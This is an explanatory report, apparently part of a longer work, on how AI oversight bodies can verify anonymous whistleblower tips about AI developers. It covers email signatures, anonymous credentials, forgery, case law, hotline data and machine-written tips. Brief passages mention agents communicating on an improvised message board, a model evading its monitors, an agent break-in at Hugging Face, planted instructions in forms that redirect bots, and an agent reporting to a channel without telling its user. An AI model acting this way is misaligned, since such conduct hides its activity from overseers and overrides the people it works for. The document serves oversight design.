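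In 2016, WikiLeaks published thousands of emails that hackers had stolen from John Podesta, the chair of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign. Carroll (2016), in *Are the Clinton WikiLeaks emails doctored, or are they authentic?*, describes one from July 2015 in which a political consultant complained that a man named Glennon kept assuring two senators that Clinton had personally told Tim Kaine he would be her running mate. Clinton did choose him a year later, but Kaine called the email "flat-out completely incorrect". A digital signature shows that nobody had altered the email, but it can't show whether Glennon was right, because the consultant was only repeating Glennon's account of a conversation between two other people.

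Readers can also read a false claim into a genuine document. PolitiFact traces "Pizzagate", the baseless allegation that Clinton and Podesta were involved in child trafficking, to an email exchange about a fundraiser at a Washington pizzeria. In December 2016, a man investigating the theory fired a rifle inside the restaurant. Nobody was hurt, and he received a four-year prison sentence (Gresko, 2017, *'Pizzagate' gunman in D.C. sentenced to four years in prison*).

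Even a document from official files may be fake. In December 2025 the US Justice Department released records about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, including a letter apparently written by him. Hours later it announced that the FBI considered the letter a forgery (CP24, 2025). The letter was in the files because a jail had received it years earlier and passed it to the FBI.

### The Killian memos

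In September 2004 CBS broadcast a report about President George W. Bush's service in the Texas Air National Guard in the early 1970s. It relied partly on memos that Bush's commander, Jerry Killian, had supposedly typed at the time. Killian had died in 1984. Bill Burkett, a former Guard officer, had given CBS copies and said he had burned the originals, so nobody could examine the ink or the paper. Typography experts soon argued that the memos looked like they had been typed on a modern word processor. Less than two weeks after the broadcast, CBS said it could not authenticate them, and Burkett admitted that he had misled the network about where he got them.

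An independent review commissioned by CBS found that the network had failed to follow basic journalistic standards. According to PBS (2005), the reviewers partly blamed excessive deference to a respected producer and the programme's anchor. The president of CBS News had urged caution before the broadcast, but afterwards he was still pressing his staff for better evidence.

The reviewers did not decide whether the memos were forgeries. Goodale (2005), in *The Flawed Report on Dan Rather*, criticised their report and described the memos only as "allegedly forged". Most experts who commented publicly thought the memos were fake. Killian's former secretary agreed and said she had not typed them, but she said they reflected what Killian had believed about Bush.

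If she was right, CBS had a sound story but tied it to documents it could not defend, and the public argument became mostly about fonts. An oversight body could make the same mistake by building its case on a leaked checklist when the company's own records would have proved the point.

### What a DKIM signature proves

Many of the Podesta emails were much easier to check than the memos because they carried a signature from DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), an anti-spam system. When a company sends an email, its server computes a short code from the text and details such as the sender, recipient, date and subject, then signs the code with a secret key. The company publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check that the signature is valid and that nobody has changed the signed parts since.

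Errata Security's *Yes, we can validate the Wikileaks emails* (2016) demonstrates this with an email suggesting that Clinton's team had seen a debate question in advance. Donna Brazile, a Democratic Party official, had suggested that somebody had doctored the email. Robert Graham, who wrote the post, found that the signature was valid. When he added one line to the message, the check failed. He offered a bitcoin, worth about $600 at the time, to anyone who could forge an email that passed the check.

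A DKIM signature identifies a mail server's owner, not the person who wrote the message. *DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) Signatures* (Kucherawy, 2011), the technical standard, explicitly separates the two. Jon Callas, one of DKIM's designers, warned that one user of a mail system can sometimes send a message in another's name and still get a valid signature. He also pointed out, in *How to prove Wikileaks' emails aren't altered* (Callas, 2016), that the secret key must be kept on a server that handles outgoing mail. A hacker who steals a company's stored mail may also take the key, and could then forge messages with any date.

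Levine, in *DKIM Key Sizes*, thought this was very unlikely for Gmail, given Google's internal security, and that the valid Gmail signatures meant the Podesta messages were real. The disagreement is mostly about who holds the key. A thief with Podesta's password could read his mail but could not sign messages as Google. A signature offers less assurance when it comes from a small company that runs its own mail server, or when the leaker is one of that company's mail administrators.

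A failed DKIM check is weak evidence that an email is fake. ProPublica's *Authenticating Email Using DKIM and ARC* explains that some servers add or remove a space in transit, which is enough to invalidate the signature. The public key needed to check an old email may also have disappeared. According to cryptographer Matthew Green's blog, Cryptography Engineering (2020), experts could check a 2015 Gmail message in 2020 only because people had saved a key that Google no longer used. An oversight body could save AI developers' public keys as they are published, at almost no cost.

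Green wants Google to publish its old secret keys so that anybody could forge old emails and thieves could no longer prove that stolen ones were real. If an AI developer did this, a leaked email would remain useful as evidence only when someone could show they had it before the key came out. Officials should therefore record a tamper-proof timestamp for each leaked email when they receive it.

A signature also cannot show which emails are missing. Bloomberg News (2025) examined thousands of Epstein's emails and found no meaningful evidence of fakery, but found that somebody had deleted some of them. *How Bloomberg reported on the Epstein emails* (Roush, 2025) quotes the reporters as saying that fewer than 1% of the recorded checks had failed. Many older messages had no usable signature, so the reporters also relied on metadata, public information and interviews.

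Sending a signed email could be dangerous for the engineer. The signature usually covers the "to" line, as it did in the email that Graham checked, so she could not delete her own address without making the signature invalid. A screenshot would hide her address but carry no signature. Emails between colleagues may also lack a signature if they never leave the company's system.

### Proving that the sender works there

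Cryptographers have found ways for a source to show that she belongs to a group without revealing which member she is. The best known is the ring signature, which *How to Leak a Secret* (Rivest, Shamir and Tauman, 2001) introduced with the example of a cabinet member leaking to a journalist.

It requires every member of the group to have a public key already. Each public key defines a calculation that anyone can do forwards but only the holder of the matching secret key can do backwards. Suppose the engineer wants to sign a message as one of 200 employees:

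1. She computes a code, k, from her message and picks a random starting number, v.
2. She picks a random number for each of her 199 colleagues and runs it forwards through that colleague's calculation. This gives her 199 results, one for each colleague.
3. A public formula, C, combines v with all 200 results, using k. She needs the answer to come back to v, which closes the ring: C(y₁, y₂, …, y₂₀₀) = v. With her colleagues' 199 results fixed, only one value for her own result will do this.
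4. She uses her secret key to work backwards from that value to the number that produces it. Her signature consists of v, the 200 numbers and the 200 public keys.

An official runs all 200 calculations forwards and checks that the ring closes. Nobody could have made it close without at least one of the 200 secret keys. The engineer's number looks as random as the others, so the official has only a 1 in 200 chance of guessing who signed, however powerful the official's computers are.

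Her colleagues don't have to agree or even know. It is harder to find a list of keys that an official can connect to the company's staff. Many software engineers publish keys on code-sharing websites, but an account there does not prove where somebody works. She should also choose a large group. If she signed as one of the six people who knew about the skipped test, the signature would give anyone who read it a list of six suspects.

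In the original scheme, an official can't tell whether two signed messages came from two employees or one. Later "linkable" versions show when the same key has signed more than once.

Zero-knowledge proofs of an email address don't require a list of keys. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The open-source project ZK Email has software that applies this to DKIM. The engineer could take any signed email the company had sent to her work address, such as a parking notice, and prove that she has a validly signed message from the company to someone at the company. The proof would hide her address and the text. She would need the original email file, and the official would need the company's public key and a trustworthy program for checking the proof. StealthNote, an experimental message board, does something similar with the digital token Google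 issues when someone signs in to a work account.

A former employee with an old email could pass the ZK Email check unless the proof also revealed a recent date. Someone who had stolen an email could pass it too. Signing in with a work account may leave a record with the employer. No oversight body appears to accept ring signatures or zero-knowledge proofs with tips yet. These methods might be most useful for filtering out senders with no connection to the company, but thousands of real employees would know nothing about the test.

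Officials can learn more by asking the engineer how she knows. If she was responsible for running the test, she knows far more than if she only read the checklist. They might also ask for the test's internal name or where the company keeps its results, and compare her answer with records they obtain later. The safest questions are about things that many employees know.

### When forgery takes minutes

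In January 2026 a Reddit user who claimed to be a software engineer accused a food delivery company of scoring its drivers by how desperate they were. The post received 86,000 upvotes. In Platformer's *Debunking the AI food delivery hoax that fooled Reddit*, Casey Newton recounts asking the supposed whistleblower for evidence. The user sent him a photograph of an Uber Eats employee badge and later an 18-page technical paper, marked "Confidential" and full of formulas and diagrams, that initially fooled him.

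Google's Gemini model detected a hidden watermark in the badge, which showed that Google's AI had generated or edited it. A former engineer at a ride-sharing company told Newton that companies do not write such papers. The paper also supported every accusation in the Reddit post, including ones that had nothing to do with its subject. The source could not suggest a colleague who might explain the paper, and he disappeared when Newton asked for his name.

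The source's refusals to give a name or a colleague were weak evidence, because an honest source might have refused too. The expert's reading was better evidence, and an oversight body could get such a reading without knowing who sent the document. The watermark was decisive in this case, but a forger can avoid watermarks by using a tool that does not add them.

Experienced reviewers may miss a good forgery. In *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?*, Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026) had AI agents change the names, addresses and identification numbers in genuine bank statements, payslips and tax forms. They gave the altered files to three people experienced in checking loan applications, without mentioning that anything was wrong. The reviewers found real evidence of forgery in 14 of 132 files, or 10.6%.

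The reviewers made all 14 discoveries by spotting numbers that did not match. They noticed the contradiction in 9 of the 23 cases where a file contradicted itself, and in 5 of the 78 where the contradiction was only between files. They never found evidence of forgery in the 31 files without a contradiction. They sometimes complained about strange backgrounds or cropped text, but genuine statements had these features too. The study is very small and comes from an anti-fraud company. It also included no genuine files, so it could not measure how often reviewers would wrongly suspect one.

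Automated detectors catch some kinds of fake more reliably than others. In *Beyond Natural Images*, Fu, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested six detectors on real photographs and AI-generated images of documents such as receipts and tickets. They set each detector to wrongly flag 5% of real images. The best one caught about 59% of the fake documents, compared with 73% of fake images of ordinary scenes. The worst caught about 5% of the fake documents.

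If an oversight body received 1,000 photographed documents and 100 were fakes of this kind, the best detector would flag 59 of the fakes and 45 genuine documents. A flagged document would have a 57% chance of being fake, and an unflagged one would still have a nearly 5% chance. Officials could use the flags to decide what to examine first, but not as grounds for rejecting a document.

Detectors of AI-written text may have fewer false alarms. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports that two commercial products, GPTZero and Pangram, rarely flagged college application essays from before ChatGPT's release. The researchers could not measure how many AI-written essays the products missed, because they did not know which applicants had used AI. Even a perfect text detector would not establish whether a leaked document or tip is genuine, because staff at AI companies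 use language models to write genuine documents, and a careful source may use one to disguise her style.

People cannot reliably tell whether a recording is real. In a 2023 experiment at University College London, listeners recognised AI-generated speech about 73% of the time, and speech generators have improved since. An official who receives a recording of a meeting should ask who attended and what happened next, because other records might confirm those details.

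When documents are easy to forge, an attachment is weaker evidence even if it is genuine. Suppose 40% of true tips include a convincing document, and only 2% of false tips did when forgery was harder. The attachment would then have a likelihood ratio of 20 and raise the 44% probability from the earlier skipped-test calculation to 94%. If forgery becomes so easy that 20% of false tips include a convincing document, the ratio falls to 2 and the probability rises only to 61%.

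A record that the sender could not have written is still useful as evidence. But the company can easily forge documents too, since a language model could produce a plausible test log in minutes. Officials therefore need some records that the people under suspicion do not control, such as a cloud provider's bills or an outside evaluator's files.

### What American courts require of an anonymous tip

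The US Supreme Court has considered several cases in which police acted on an anonymous tip. In Illinois v. Gates (1983), an unsigned letter accused a married couple of dealing drugs. It predicted that the wife would drive their car to Florida and that the husband would fly down a few days later and drive it back. Police confirmed that he flew to Florida and set off north by car with his wife. The Court upheld the search warrant, although the letter had wrongly predicted that the wife would fly home. It ruled that judges should consider all the circumstances together, so strong corroboration can make up for knowing little about the source. The accurate predictions mattered because a stranger would probably not have known the couple's travel plans.

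In Florida v. J.L. (2000), an anonymous caller told police that a young man in a plaid shirt at a particular bus stop was carrying a gun. Officers searched him and found a gun. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that the search was illegal. Anybody at the bus stop could have described his shirt, so the accurate description did not show that the caller knew about the gun.

Navarette v. California (2014) reached the opposite result by five votes to four. A caller to the emergency number said that a pickup truck had just forced her off the road, and gave its licence plate. Officers followed the truck for about five minutes without seeing any bad driving, but stopped it anyway and found marijuana. The majority considered the tip reliable enough to justify the stop because the caller was describing something she had just experienced, and because anyone making a false report would risk being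 traced through the emergency system. The dissenters doubted that the caller knew she could be traced.

These cases suggest how to weigh details in a tip about an AI company. If the engineer correctly gives the company's address and the name of its safety director, she has shown no more inside knowledge than the caller in the bus stop case. If she correctly predicts that the company will open the unreleased model to another research team next Monday, she probably has inside knowledge, though she might still be wrong about the test.

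The cases concern the Fourth Amendment's limits on police searches and stops, which intrude on people much more than a letter requesting information does, so they do not set the standard for opening a regulatory inquiry. In United States v. Morton Salt (1950), the Supreme Court held that an agency may demand information merely because it suspects a violation, or even because it wants assurance that there isn't one. The demand must be within the agency's authority, reasonably specific and relevant to the inquiry. So an anonymous tip could justify a request for test records even if it could not justify a search of the engineer's office, provided the agency has a law to enforce. European and British bodies follow their own rules.

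### Checking the skipped-test tip

Nuclear inspectors already have a method for checking a tip without revealing that they received one. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) *Inspections to Review Allegations* (2002) tells inspectors to make the visit look routine. They should start near the subject of the tip, but not so near that they seem to be looking for a particular problem. If the company asks whether somebody complained, they reply that they cannot discuss it. The inspection report must not mention the tip. The NRC's current index still lists the procedure.

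The NRC can also pass a tip to the company and ask it to investigate. The watchdog group POGO argued in a letter to the agency that the NRC could largely avoid exposing sources by investigating most tips itself. That seems right for the skipped test, because the company would have to know the accusation to investigate it. Lochbaum (2013) writes in *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #8* that the NRC accepts anonymous tips but would rather know the source. An official who doesn't know who sent a tip may be more likely to expose her by accident.

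An AI oversight body could adapt this approach by asking for records in the following order.

| Step | What to request | What it can show | Risk to the engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | From several developers: a list of internal models, with dates of first use and of each safety test, and an order to preserve the records | Whether the company admits the gap | Low |
| 2 | Test logs for several models, with settings and raw results | Whether staff ran the promised test on the right version | Low if the request covers many tests |
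| 3 | Compute records for the same months | When the company's computers ran the test, and when research teams began using the model | Low |
| 4 | Access records for the models, by team | How widely staff used the model before the test | High if the request includes document access |
| 5 | Interviews with staff from several teams | Why nobody ran the test, and who decided | High |

Before step 1, officials should write down what they would expect to find if the engineer is right and what they would expect if she is wrong. Otherwise they may treat any untidy record as confirmation. Above all, they need to know what day research teams first used the model and what day somebody ran the test.

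Officials should demand the test logs and compute records in the same letter, so that the company has less opportunity to adjust one to match the other. An employee can edit a test log, but compute records come from the software that assigns jobs to machines, and usually belong to a different team. If the log shows a test on 3 March but the compute records show no matching job that week, officials should ask why. There may be a good explanation, since a small test can run inside a larger job or under another name. If the company rents its computers, the cloud provider may also have records, though they would probably show how much computing the company used rather than what it was for.

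The NRC tells inspectors to look for erasures on paper records, because staff normally cross out an error and initial the correction. In digital records, officials can compare the date in a log with the file's creation or last-modified date. They should therefore ask for the original files rather than a summary, which a company can easily tidy up.

The access records require the most care. Officials need to know when teams used the model, which they can learn from totals for each team without asking who opened the launch checklist. If they asked for those names, the company would learn which document had leaked and would have a list of suspects.

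Interviews come last because they reveal the most about what officials already know. By then, officials should have found discrepancies in the records that they can ask about without mentioning the tip. The NRC advises inspectors to speak to as many people connected with the subject as possible, one at a time, and to look for inconsistencies between their accounts. Here, officials might ask 20 people from the research, safety and infrastructure teams the same basic questions. The engineer should be among them only if a routine inspection would include someone in her job. If officials don't know who she is, they should choose people by role and avoid interviewing only the six who knew.

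Sometimes there isn't time to follow this order. If inspectors learn from a tip that somebody is about to receive a dangerous dose of radiation, the NRC tells them to intervene at once but still not reveal the source. If the engineer's message suggested that the new model was already evading its monitors, officials should first ask the company to restrict the model and preserve its logs.

The records may still not settle the question. If the company produces a log and a matching compute job but the engineer insists that the job was a different test, a specialist can compare the raw results with her explanation. If only the leaked checklist could settle the matter, investigators should ask her before they show it to anyone at the company. She may know how many people had that version, and she may prefer to let the inquiry fail.

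## False reports: hotline data, a factory experiment and machine-written tips

Officials who cannot confirm the skipped-test tip still need some idea why, because the next tip may look the same. A competitor or an angry former employee might have invented the story. The engineer might have made an honest mistake, such as searching under the wrong name for a test that a colleague had run, or she might be repeating a rumour. Or the company might have skipped the test, but the records are missing or the officials have no power to see them.

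All of these tips could be grouped together in a regulator's statistics, but they call for different remedies. Penalties deter lies but also frighten people who think they might be mistaken. A form that asks how the sender knows will expose many rumours and some mistakes. If a claim is true but nobody can prove it, officials need better access to evidence, and screening senders more strictly won't help.

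### What companies' hotlines find

The largest set of figures comes from hotlines that organisations run for their own staff. NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) covers 2.37 million reports that 4,052 organisations received in 2025. NAVEX sells hotlines, so it has an interest in showing that they work. Its customers' own investigators decided which reports were true, and the data leave out customers that received fewer than ten reports (Morrison, *Benchmarking*, 2026).

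The median organisation substantiated 50% of its named reports and 34% of its anonymous ones. The rate for anonymous reports has barely changed since 2022. The median for all reports was 44%, but rates ranged from 8% to 83% even after excluding the top and bottom tenth of organisations. This range probably reflects differences in how organisations investigate as well as in what people tell them.

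The true gap in confirmation rates between named and anonymous reports may be wider than 16 points, because NAVEX leaves out cases that investigators closed for lack of information. Suppose an organisation receives 100 reports of each kind and sets aside 10 named and 40 anonymous ones as too vague. If it confirms 45 of the remaining 90 named reports and 20 of the remaining 60 anonymous ones, its published rates will be 50% and 33%. If it counted all the reports it received, the rates would be 45% and 20%.

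However, anonymity may not cause the whole gap, because people choose it more often for some subjects than for others.

| Subject of report | Share sent anonymously | Share substantiated |
|---|---|---|
| Imminent threat to people, animals or property | 7% | 83% |
| Data privacy | 8% | 74% |
| Product quality and safety | 18% | 69% |
| Health and safety | 30% | 64% |
| Accounting and auditing | 29% | 46% |
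| Harassment | 41% | 45% |
| Discrimination | 40% | 32% |
| Retaliation | 31% | 16% |

People usually give their names when they report an imminent threat or a privacy breach, and investigators usually confirm these reports. Discrimination and harassment are harder to prove and attract many more anonymous reports. Some of the difference between 50% and 34% must therefore come from what the reports are about, though NAVEX does not give separate named and anonymous rates for each subject. In the median organisation, web reports were anonymous more often than telephone reports (71% against 50%), yet investigators confirmed a larger share of them (39% against 33%). Perhaps people are more precise when they have time to write.

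Substantiation rates seem to depend heavily on how easy a claim is to prove. A privacy breach tends to leave records, while proving retaliation requires evidence of a manager's motive. The rate for accounting reports fell from 61% to 46% in a single year, probably not because employees became that much less honest. The skipped-test tip is more like a privacy report, because a log should exist, while a tip that executives don't take safety seriously is more like a retaliation report.

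None of this measures how common lies are. NAVEX counts any report that proves inaccurate as unsubstantiated, whatever the sender believed, and an investigator who finds no proof may also close a true report that way. The 34% figure therefore does not show that two-thirds of anonymous senders are malicious, or even mistaken.

In the median organisation, 31% of anonymous senders returned to the system after filing their report, up from 26% the year before. An oversight body with a two-way mailbox should expect most of its follow-up questions to go unanswered. It would do better to ask the essential questions on the form, such as how the sender knows and where the company keeps the records.

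### Companies with more reports

Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, studied nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 listed US companies. They looked at how much information each report contained, how thoroughly managers reviewed it, how long the review took and what came of it. The data were about 15 years of NAVEX's records, according to the legal news site JD Supra.

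According to a summary by the anti-corruption research centre U4, companies with more internal reports faced fewer government fines and lawsuits, and the sums involved were smaller. They were also more profitable relative to their assets. In an earlier summary of the work, *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements*, Stubben and Welch (2018) argued that a large number of reports need not mean that a company has more problems, and may mean that managers are trying to deal with problems before they end up in court.

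The study was not an experiment, and well-run companies may both encourage reports and break fewer laws. A busy hotline might also keep some complaints away from regulators, which would reduce fines without reducing wrongdoing. The result is still a good reason not to punish an AI developer for receiving many internal reports. NAVEX's median is 1.65 reports a year for every 100 employees. At that rate, a developer with 5,000 staff would receive about 80, many of them about colleagues rather than models. If it received only three, a regulator might reasonably ask whether staff trust the channel.

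Welch also concluded from the same records, in an article for NAVEX, that second-hand reports were more valuable and credible than people used to think. An employee who passes on what a colleague saw may have less to fear than the colleague does. Officials should therefore not dismiss a tip just because the sender didn't witness the event.

### Why responding to every tip can silence people

The economists Sylvain Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel modeled how a manager can stop employees from reporting him even when nobody reveals their names. In the model, an employee can see whether her manager is doing something wrong, and she sends a private message to an authority. The manager never sees the message, but he can see whether an investigation follows, and he can warn the employee in advance that he will punish her if one does.

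Suppose the authority investigates every report and nothing else. An investigation then proves that the employee reported, so the manager's threat is convincing. She stays silent, and he never has to carry it out. The authority receives no complaints and may conclude that nothing is wrong.

The threat is weaker if the authority sometimes investigates without a report. The manager would then sometimes have to punish the employee even when she had kept quiet, and punishing people hurts him too. She also gains less from silence, since he may punish her anyway. The authority can protect her further by not visibly responding to some reports. In the model, the authority gets useful information only if a report doesn't raise the chance of an investigation too much.

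An example with invented numbers illustrates how much each measure helps. Suppose the engineer is the only person who could have reported, and her manager thinks there is a 10% chance that she has. If the oversight body investigates every tip and nothing else, an inquiry raises his suspicion to 100%. If it also investigates a random quarter of the companies it has heard nothing about, an inquiry is four times as likely after a tip as without one, so his suspicion rises only to about 31%. If the body also ignores a random quarter of tips, the figure drops to 25%.

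Nearly all the protection in this example comes from the random inspections, so the body would lose little by acting on every credible warning about a dangerous model. Ignoring such a warning to stay unpredictable would be hard to justify. A body that asked several developers the same question at once, as the European AI Office did in August 2026, would get a similar benefit without leaving any tip unanswered. It could also vary how long it waits before acting on non-urgent tips.

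### The garment-factory experiment

In *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (2023), Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues tested a related idea with a large clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh. Its senior managers wanted to know how much harassment there was so they could improve their policies, according to the researchers' account on VoxDev. Workers had good reason to be afraid of reporting. The account cites research in which people who reported violence by a colleague suffered large losses of employment and earnings for at least five years.

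The researchers surveyed workers by telephone and randomly varied the survey method. J-PAL's *A Safer Monitoring Tool to Help Workers Report Harassment in Bangladesh* gives the sample size as 2,245 workers. In the ordinary version, an interviewer asked directly about harassment. In the version the researchers call "hard garbling", the system recorded a random subset of answers as complaints, whatever the workers had said, so a worker whose record showed a complaint could say the computer had entered it.

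| Type of harassment | Reported when asked directly | Increase with garbling | Resulting rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | 1.5% | 290% | about 6% |
| Sexual | 1.8% | 271% | about 7% |
| Threatening behaviour | 9.9% | 45% | about 14% |

These rates exclude the complaints the system added. The researchers had no independent record of what happened in the factory, so some of the extra reports might be false. But a worker gained little by inventing a complaint that nobody could attribute to her, so it seems more likely that direct questions missed most of the physical and sexual harassment.

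Two gentler measures, having interviewers build more rapport with workers and leaving out which team a worker belonged to, had no significant effect. Boudreau and colleagues point out that without team data, the company also cannot work out how harassment varies between teams. With team data, they found that harassment was widespread, that it was not all due to a small minority of managers, and that victims were often isolated within their teams. Isolated victims would be especially exposed if a complaint from their team became known.

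The arithmetic shows how a survey can be accurate when its individual records are not. Suppose a system records one "no" in five as a complaint. Out of 1,000 workers, 60 say yes and 940 say no. The system adds 188 of the noes to the 60, giving 248 recorded complaints. Anyone who knows the rule can recover the true share:

true share = (recorded share − 0.2) ÷ 0.8 = (0.248 − 0.2) ÷ 0.8 = 6%

With a sample of this size, chance could move the estimate to anywhere between about 3% and 9%. That is precise enough for a company to conclude that it has a problem. But each of the 248 recorded complaints has only a 24% chance of being real, so it would be unfair to discipline a manager because of a single complaint.

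This is why the method does not suit a single grave allegation. If only six people could know about a skipped test and all six say that nothing happened, the system still has a 74% chance of recording at least one complaint. An investigator also needs to know which model was involved and in which week, and can't learn this from a yes-or-no answer that the computer might have supplied.

The 5% base rate in the skipped-test calculation was only an assumption. An AI oversight body could also use garbling in a yearly survey that asks staff at every developer whether their team had used a model before its promised safety tests were complete. The answers would show how many staff knew of a skipped test rather than how many tests companies had skipped, since several people may know about the same one. They would still give officials a better idea of which companies to inspect at random and how far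 to believe the next tip.

### Reports that wait for a match

An information escrow holds a report until someone else makes a matching one. The legal scholars Ian Ayres and Cait Unkovic set out the idea in 2012, and the nonprofit Psst offers technology workers a version of it through its online safe. A source who fears being the first or only accuser may be willing to write her report much earlier if she knows it will stay sealed until a colleague reports the same thing. The recipient benefits too, because matching reports are more convincing if they are independent.

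The disadvantage is that some reports are never matched. Suppose each person who knows about a skipped test has an independent 20% chance of reporting it to an ordinary inbox. The table shows how often an oversight body would learn of the skipped test, including if an escrow doubled each person's chance of reporting.

| People who know | Ordinary inbox | Escrow, same willingness | Escrow, double the willingness |
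|---|---|---|---|
| Six | 74% | 34% | 77% |
| Two | 36% | 4% | 16% |
| One | 20% | 0% | 0% |

An escrow that makes people twice as willing to report does slightly better than an inbox when there are six potential sources, but much worse when there are two. With only one, it never releases a report, even if the danger is serious. It is therefore better suited to repeated misconduct, such as harassment by one manager or a company's habit of pressuring safety staff, than to a secret decision that only a few people know about.

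Waiting for a match also delays reports. If an escrow had held a report about OpenAI's agents from May 2026 until after the break-in at Hugging Face, the report would have come too late to prevent it. An escrow could let each source choose a date on which it will release her report even without a match, or let her waive the match requirement if the danger becomes urgent.

The operator also has to decide what counts as a match. Two engineers may use different code names for the same model, and the system could miss the match unless sources enter facts in a standard form. A dishonest source might also send two reports to create a false match. To prevent that, the operator would probably have to know who its sources are, even if it never tells the regulator.

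### Machine-written reports

Until recently, a long, orderly report was some evidence that its author had put effort into it. Maintainers of free software were among the first to find that this was no longer true. The curl project, which makes a widely used data transfer program, ran a bug bounty that paid people for reporting security flaws. In May 2025 its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, complained that AI-written reports were overwhelming the project. Willison (2025) quotes him as saying that everyone who submitted a report would have to state whether they had used AI, and that he would instantly ban anyone who sent what the project considered "AI slop". Stenberg wrote that curl had not yet received a single valid security report produced with AI help.

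The measures did not stop the bad reports, and curl ended its bounty in January 2026. AI tools can find real flaws, and in the autumn of 2025 Stenberg praised a long list of genuine bugs that a researcher had found with them. But the reward gave people with no expertise a reason to submit whatever a chatbot produced, while a volunteer might need hours to establish that a plausible report was nonsense. Stenberg's remedies would be less useful to an anonymous inbox, because a banned sender can come back as someone else.

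Chatbots, as well as money, can cause such floods. Koebler (2026), in *ChatGPT Keeps Telling People 404 Media Can Solve Their Tech Support Problems*, describes dozens of clearly AI-generated tips that his news site, 404 Media, received in a few months. A man in Russia who had lost his Instagram account asked ChatGPT how to get it back. The chatbot suggested that he contact journalists, gave him Koebler's address and wrote the email. An Italian painter with a similar complaint attached an "evidence dossier" of nine screenshots. Another man's email, about the unreliability of his ChatGPT assistant, came from the assistant, which he called Captain NORBERTA. The email had three PDFs attached, including a "verified evidence appendix".

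These senders were not lying, and most seem to have had real problems. The chatbots had written up ordinary customer complaints in the language of an investigation. Koebler welcomed some of the AI-generated tips because they raised matters of public concern, so he could not discard every tip that sounded machine-written. An oversight body would have the same difficulty.

Koebler found the cause by writing back to the senders and asking how they had found him. An oversight body could do the same through a two-way mailbox, though only some senders would reply. It could also publish a clear list of what it does not handle, which chatbots might repeat to users. The European AI Office allows only people with a professional connection to a company to use its tool, and this rule should also help if chatbots describe it accurately.

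### Reports from AI agents

AI agents have begun to send people messages with no obvious human author. In September 2026, the security expert Bruce Schneier published two emails in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*. Both senders described themselves as autonomous agents. The first said it had been given a server, $4.75 and 24 hours to turn the money into $10, and listed obstacles such as tests designed to block bots. The second reported a survey of 257 application forms on a network of discussion sites, in which eight forms contained instructions intended for bots rather than people. Tom's Guide reports that researchers who study AI consciousness have received similar messages.

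One reader suggested that a person might be pretending to be an agent. Schneier replied that this was possible, though both emails read like AI writing. The sender's identity hardly matters for the survey, because the sender published the data and anyone can look at the forms. A claim about a company's private systems would be harder to assess, since officials could not tell whether it came from an agent inside the company, an agent elsewhere or a person using a chatbot.

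Two new hotlines let AI agents report suspected misbehaviour by other agents, according to Euronews' *Got a rogue AI?* (2026). Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three investigators who studied the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI's offices, launched a hotline for agents that September. Neither hotline appears to have published figures on the reports received, so there is no evidence yet on whether agents use them or how accurate their reports are.

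The case for machine-written tips is that AI agents have access to a lot of information. *AIs as Whistleblowers* points out that agents doing research inside a company can often read its files and its staff's messages, and that AI monitors read the logs of people and other AI systems. It argues that developers could probably train such systems to investigate suspicious evidence and report it when appropriate. In one example, an agent uses the company's internal whistleblowing channel without telling the person it is working for. In May 2026, an agent with access to the right logs might have noticed other agents using an improvised message board, and could have reported it within minutes.

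Anthropic has been cautious about letting models report misconduct. In October 2025 it tested how different models, acting as agents in fictional organisations, responded to apparent misconduct. SiliconANGLE (2025) quotes the company's view that reporting is "not generally appropriate behavior for current AI systems", partly because confused attempts could leak private information. Some models tried to report conduct that the test had made explicitly harmless, such as a company putting sugar in sweets. Models have improved greatly since then, but a capable agent can still lack the context to recognise that an odd instruction is part of a test.

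A thousand matching reports from agents may be little better evidence than one, because copies of the same model that read the same log will tend to make the same mistake. Outsiders could also manipulate agents. The application forms in the second email to Schneier contained text that changed what a bot would write, and a competitor could plant a false accusation in a document in much the same way. A report from an agent is most useful when it gives the location of a log that a person can read. Officials can then treat it like any other anonymous tip and ask the company to preserve the log.

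### When a doubtful tip is worth checking

In the original skipped-test calculation, a tip raised the probability of a skipped test from 5% to 44%, because only 2% of the launches with a completed test drew a false tip. If accusations become so easy to make that 20% of those launches draw one, the likelihood ratio falls from 15 to 1.5. A tip then moves the odds only from 1:19 to 1.5:19, a probability of about 7%. Out of 1,000 launches, the body still receives 15 true tips, but the number of false ones rises from 19 to 190.

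A tip with a 7% chance of being right may still be worth checking. A check pays for itself on average if:

probability that the claim is true > cost of the check ÷ benefit of finding out

Suppose a letter asking for the date and log of the test takes officials 20 hours and would settle the matter, and they would work up to 2,000 hours to discover a skipped test in time. The letter is worth sending if the tip has more than a 1% chance of being true. If the company needs another 80 hours to answer and the officials count those hours too, the threshold rises to 5%, just below 7%. If the letter would expose a skipped test only half the time, the threshold doubles. If the officials cannot act on what they learn, the benefit may be too small to justify any check.

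A full inquiry that takes 200 hours of officials' time has a threshold of 10%, so it would be a reasonable response to a tip with a 44% chance of being true but not to one with a 7% chance. The flood therefore changes what officials should do first, although the letter is still worthwhile.

By the same reasoning, if officials ignore the company's costs, they should send the letter even without a tip, because the 5% base rate is already above 1%. But they don't have enough staff to write about all 1,000 launches, which would take 20,000 hours, or about a year's work for ten employees. Letters about a smaller random sample of launches would still catch some skipped tests, and would make it harder for companies to tell which letters had followed a tip.

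The shortage of staff is also why false tips are so damaging. Before the flood of false tips, a small team with 700 hours to spare could send a letter about all 34 tips and find all 15 skipped tests. Afterwards it could follow up only 35 of the 205 tips, and if it chose them at random it would find two or three skipped tests.

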